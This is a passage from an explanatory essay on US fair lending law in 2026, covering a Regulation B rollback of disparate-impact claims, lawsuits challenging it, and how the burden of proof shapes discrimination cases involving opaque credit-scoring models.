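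The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes a lawsuit against it by two housing and community groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. The losing side will probably appeal, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second lawsuit, filed on October 29 by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

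Other federal agencies have given up such claims, following an executive order from April 2025. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing them in August 2026. An executive order doesn't repeal a statute, though. Congress wrote claims based on unequal results into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. People who are refused a job or a mortgage may therefore still have a claim that someone refused a credit card lacks.

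For now, federal credit rules require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but don't prohibit unjustified disparities in results. Supporters of output testing want nearly the reverse. A lender that deliberately uses postcodes to exclude an ethnic group is still breaking the law. But a model usually picks up such proxies during training without anyone intending it, and the lender can truthfully state its reasons in every refusal letter. Gillis and Spiess wanted discrimination law to put more weight on outcomes. The CFPB has moved the other way, which makes the lender's intentions more important and leaves applicants with few ways to discover them.

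### What the burden of proof decides

Suppose 100 employers have opaque pay systems and pay women less on average. Seventy of them discriminate. The other 30 don't, but have kept no records that would prove it. If employees bear the burden of proof, all 100 employers win, including the 70 that discriminate, but if employers bear it, all 100 lose, including the 30 that did nothing wrong. In choosing a rule, the judge is choosing between these two errors, because neither rule helps her tell which employers discriminate.

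The rule in Danfoss is still defensible, because the employer chose the pay system and can change it. The 30 innocent employers can start keeping records, publish their criteria or adopt a simpler system, and fewer cases will then depend on the burden of proof. An employee can do none of these things. The argument is weaker where nobody can produce the evidence at a reasonable cost. A small lender that buys a score from a credit bureau may know little more about it than the applicant does.

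People who disagree about explanation can all accept such a rule. A supporter of output testing would expect the lender to clear itself with test results, Kroll would want to see its design decisions, and Rudin would tell it to use a model that people can understand. Courts can apply the rule for years without deciding which of them is right.

Changing the rule doesn't make a system fairer. On July 21, 2026, Regulation B stopped allowing claims that a lender's model disadvantaged group B without justification. The model, the applicants and the people it wrongly refused were the same as the day before.
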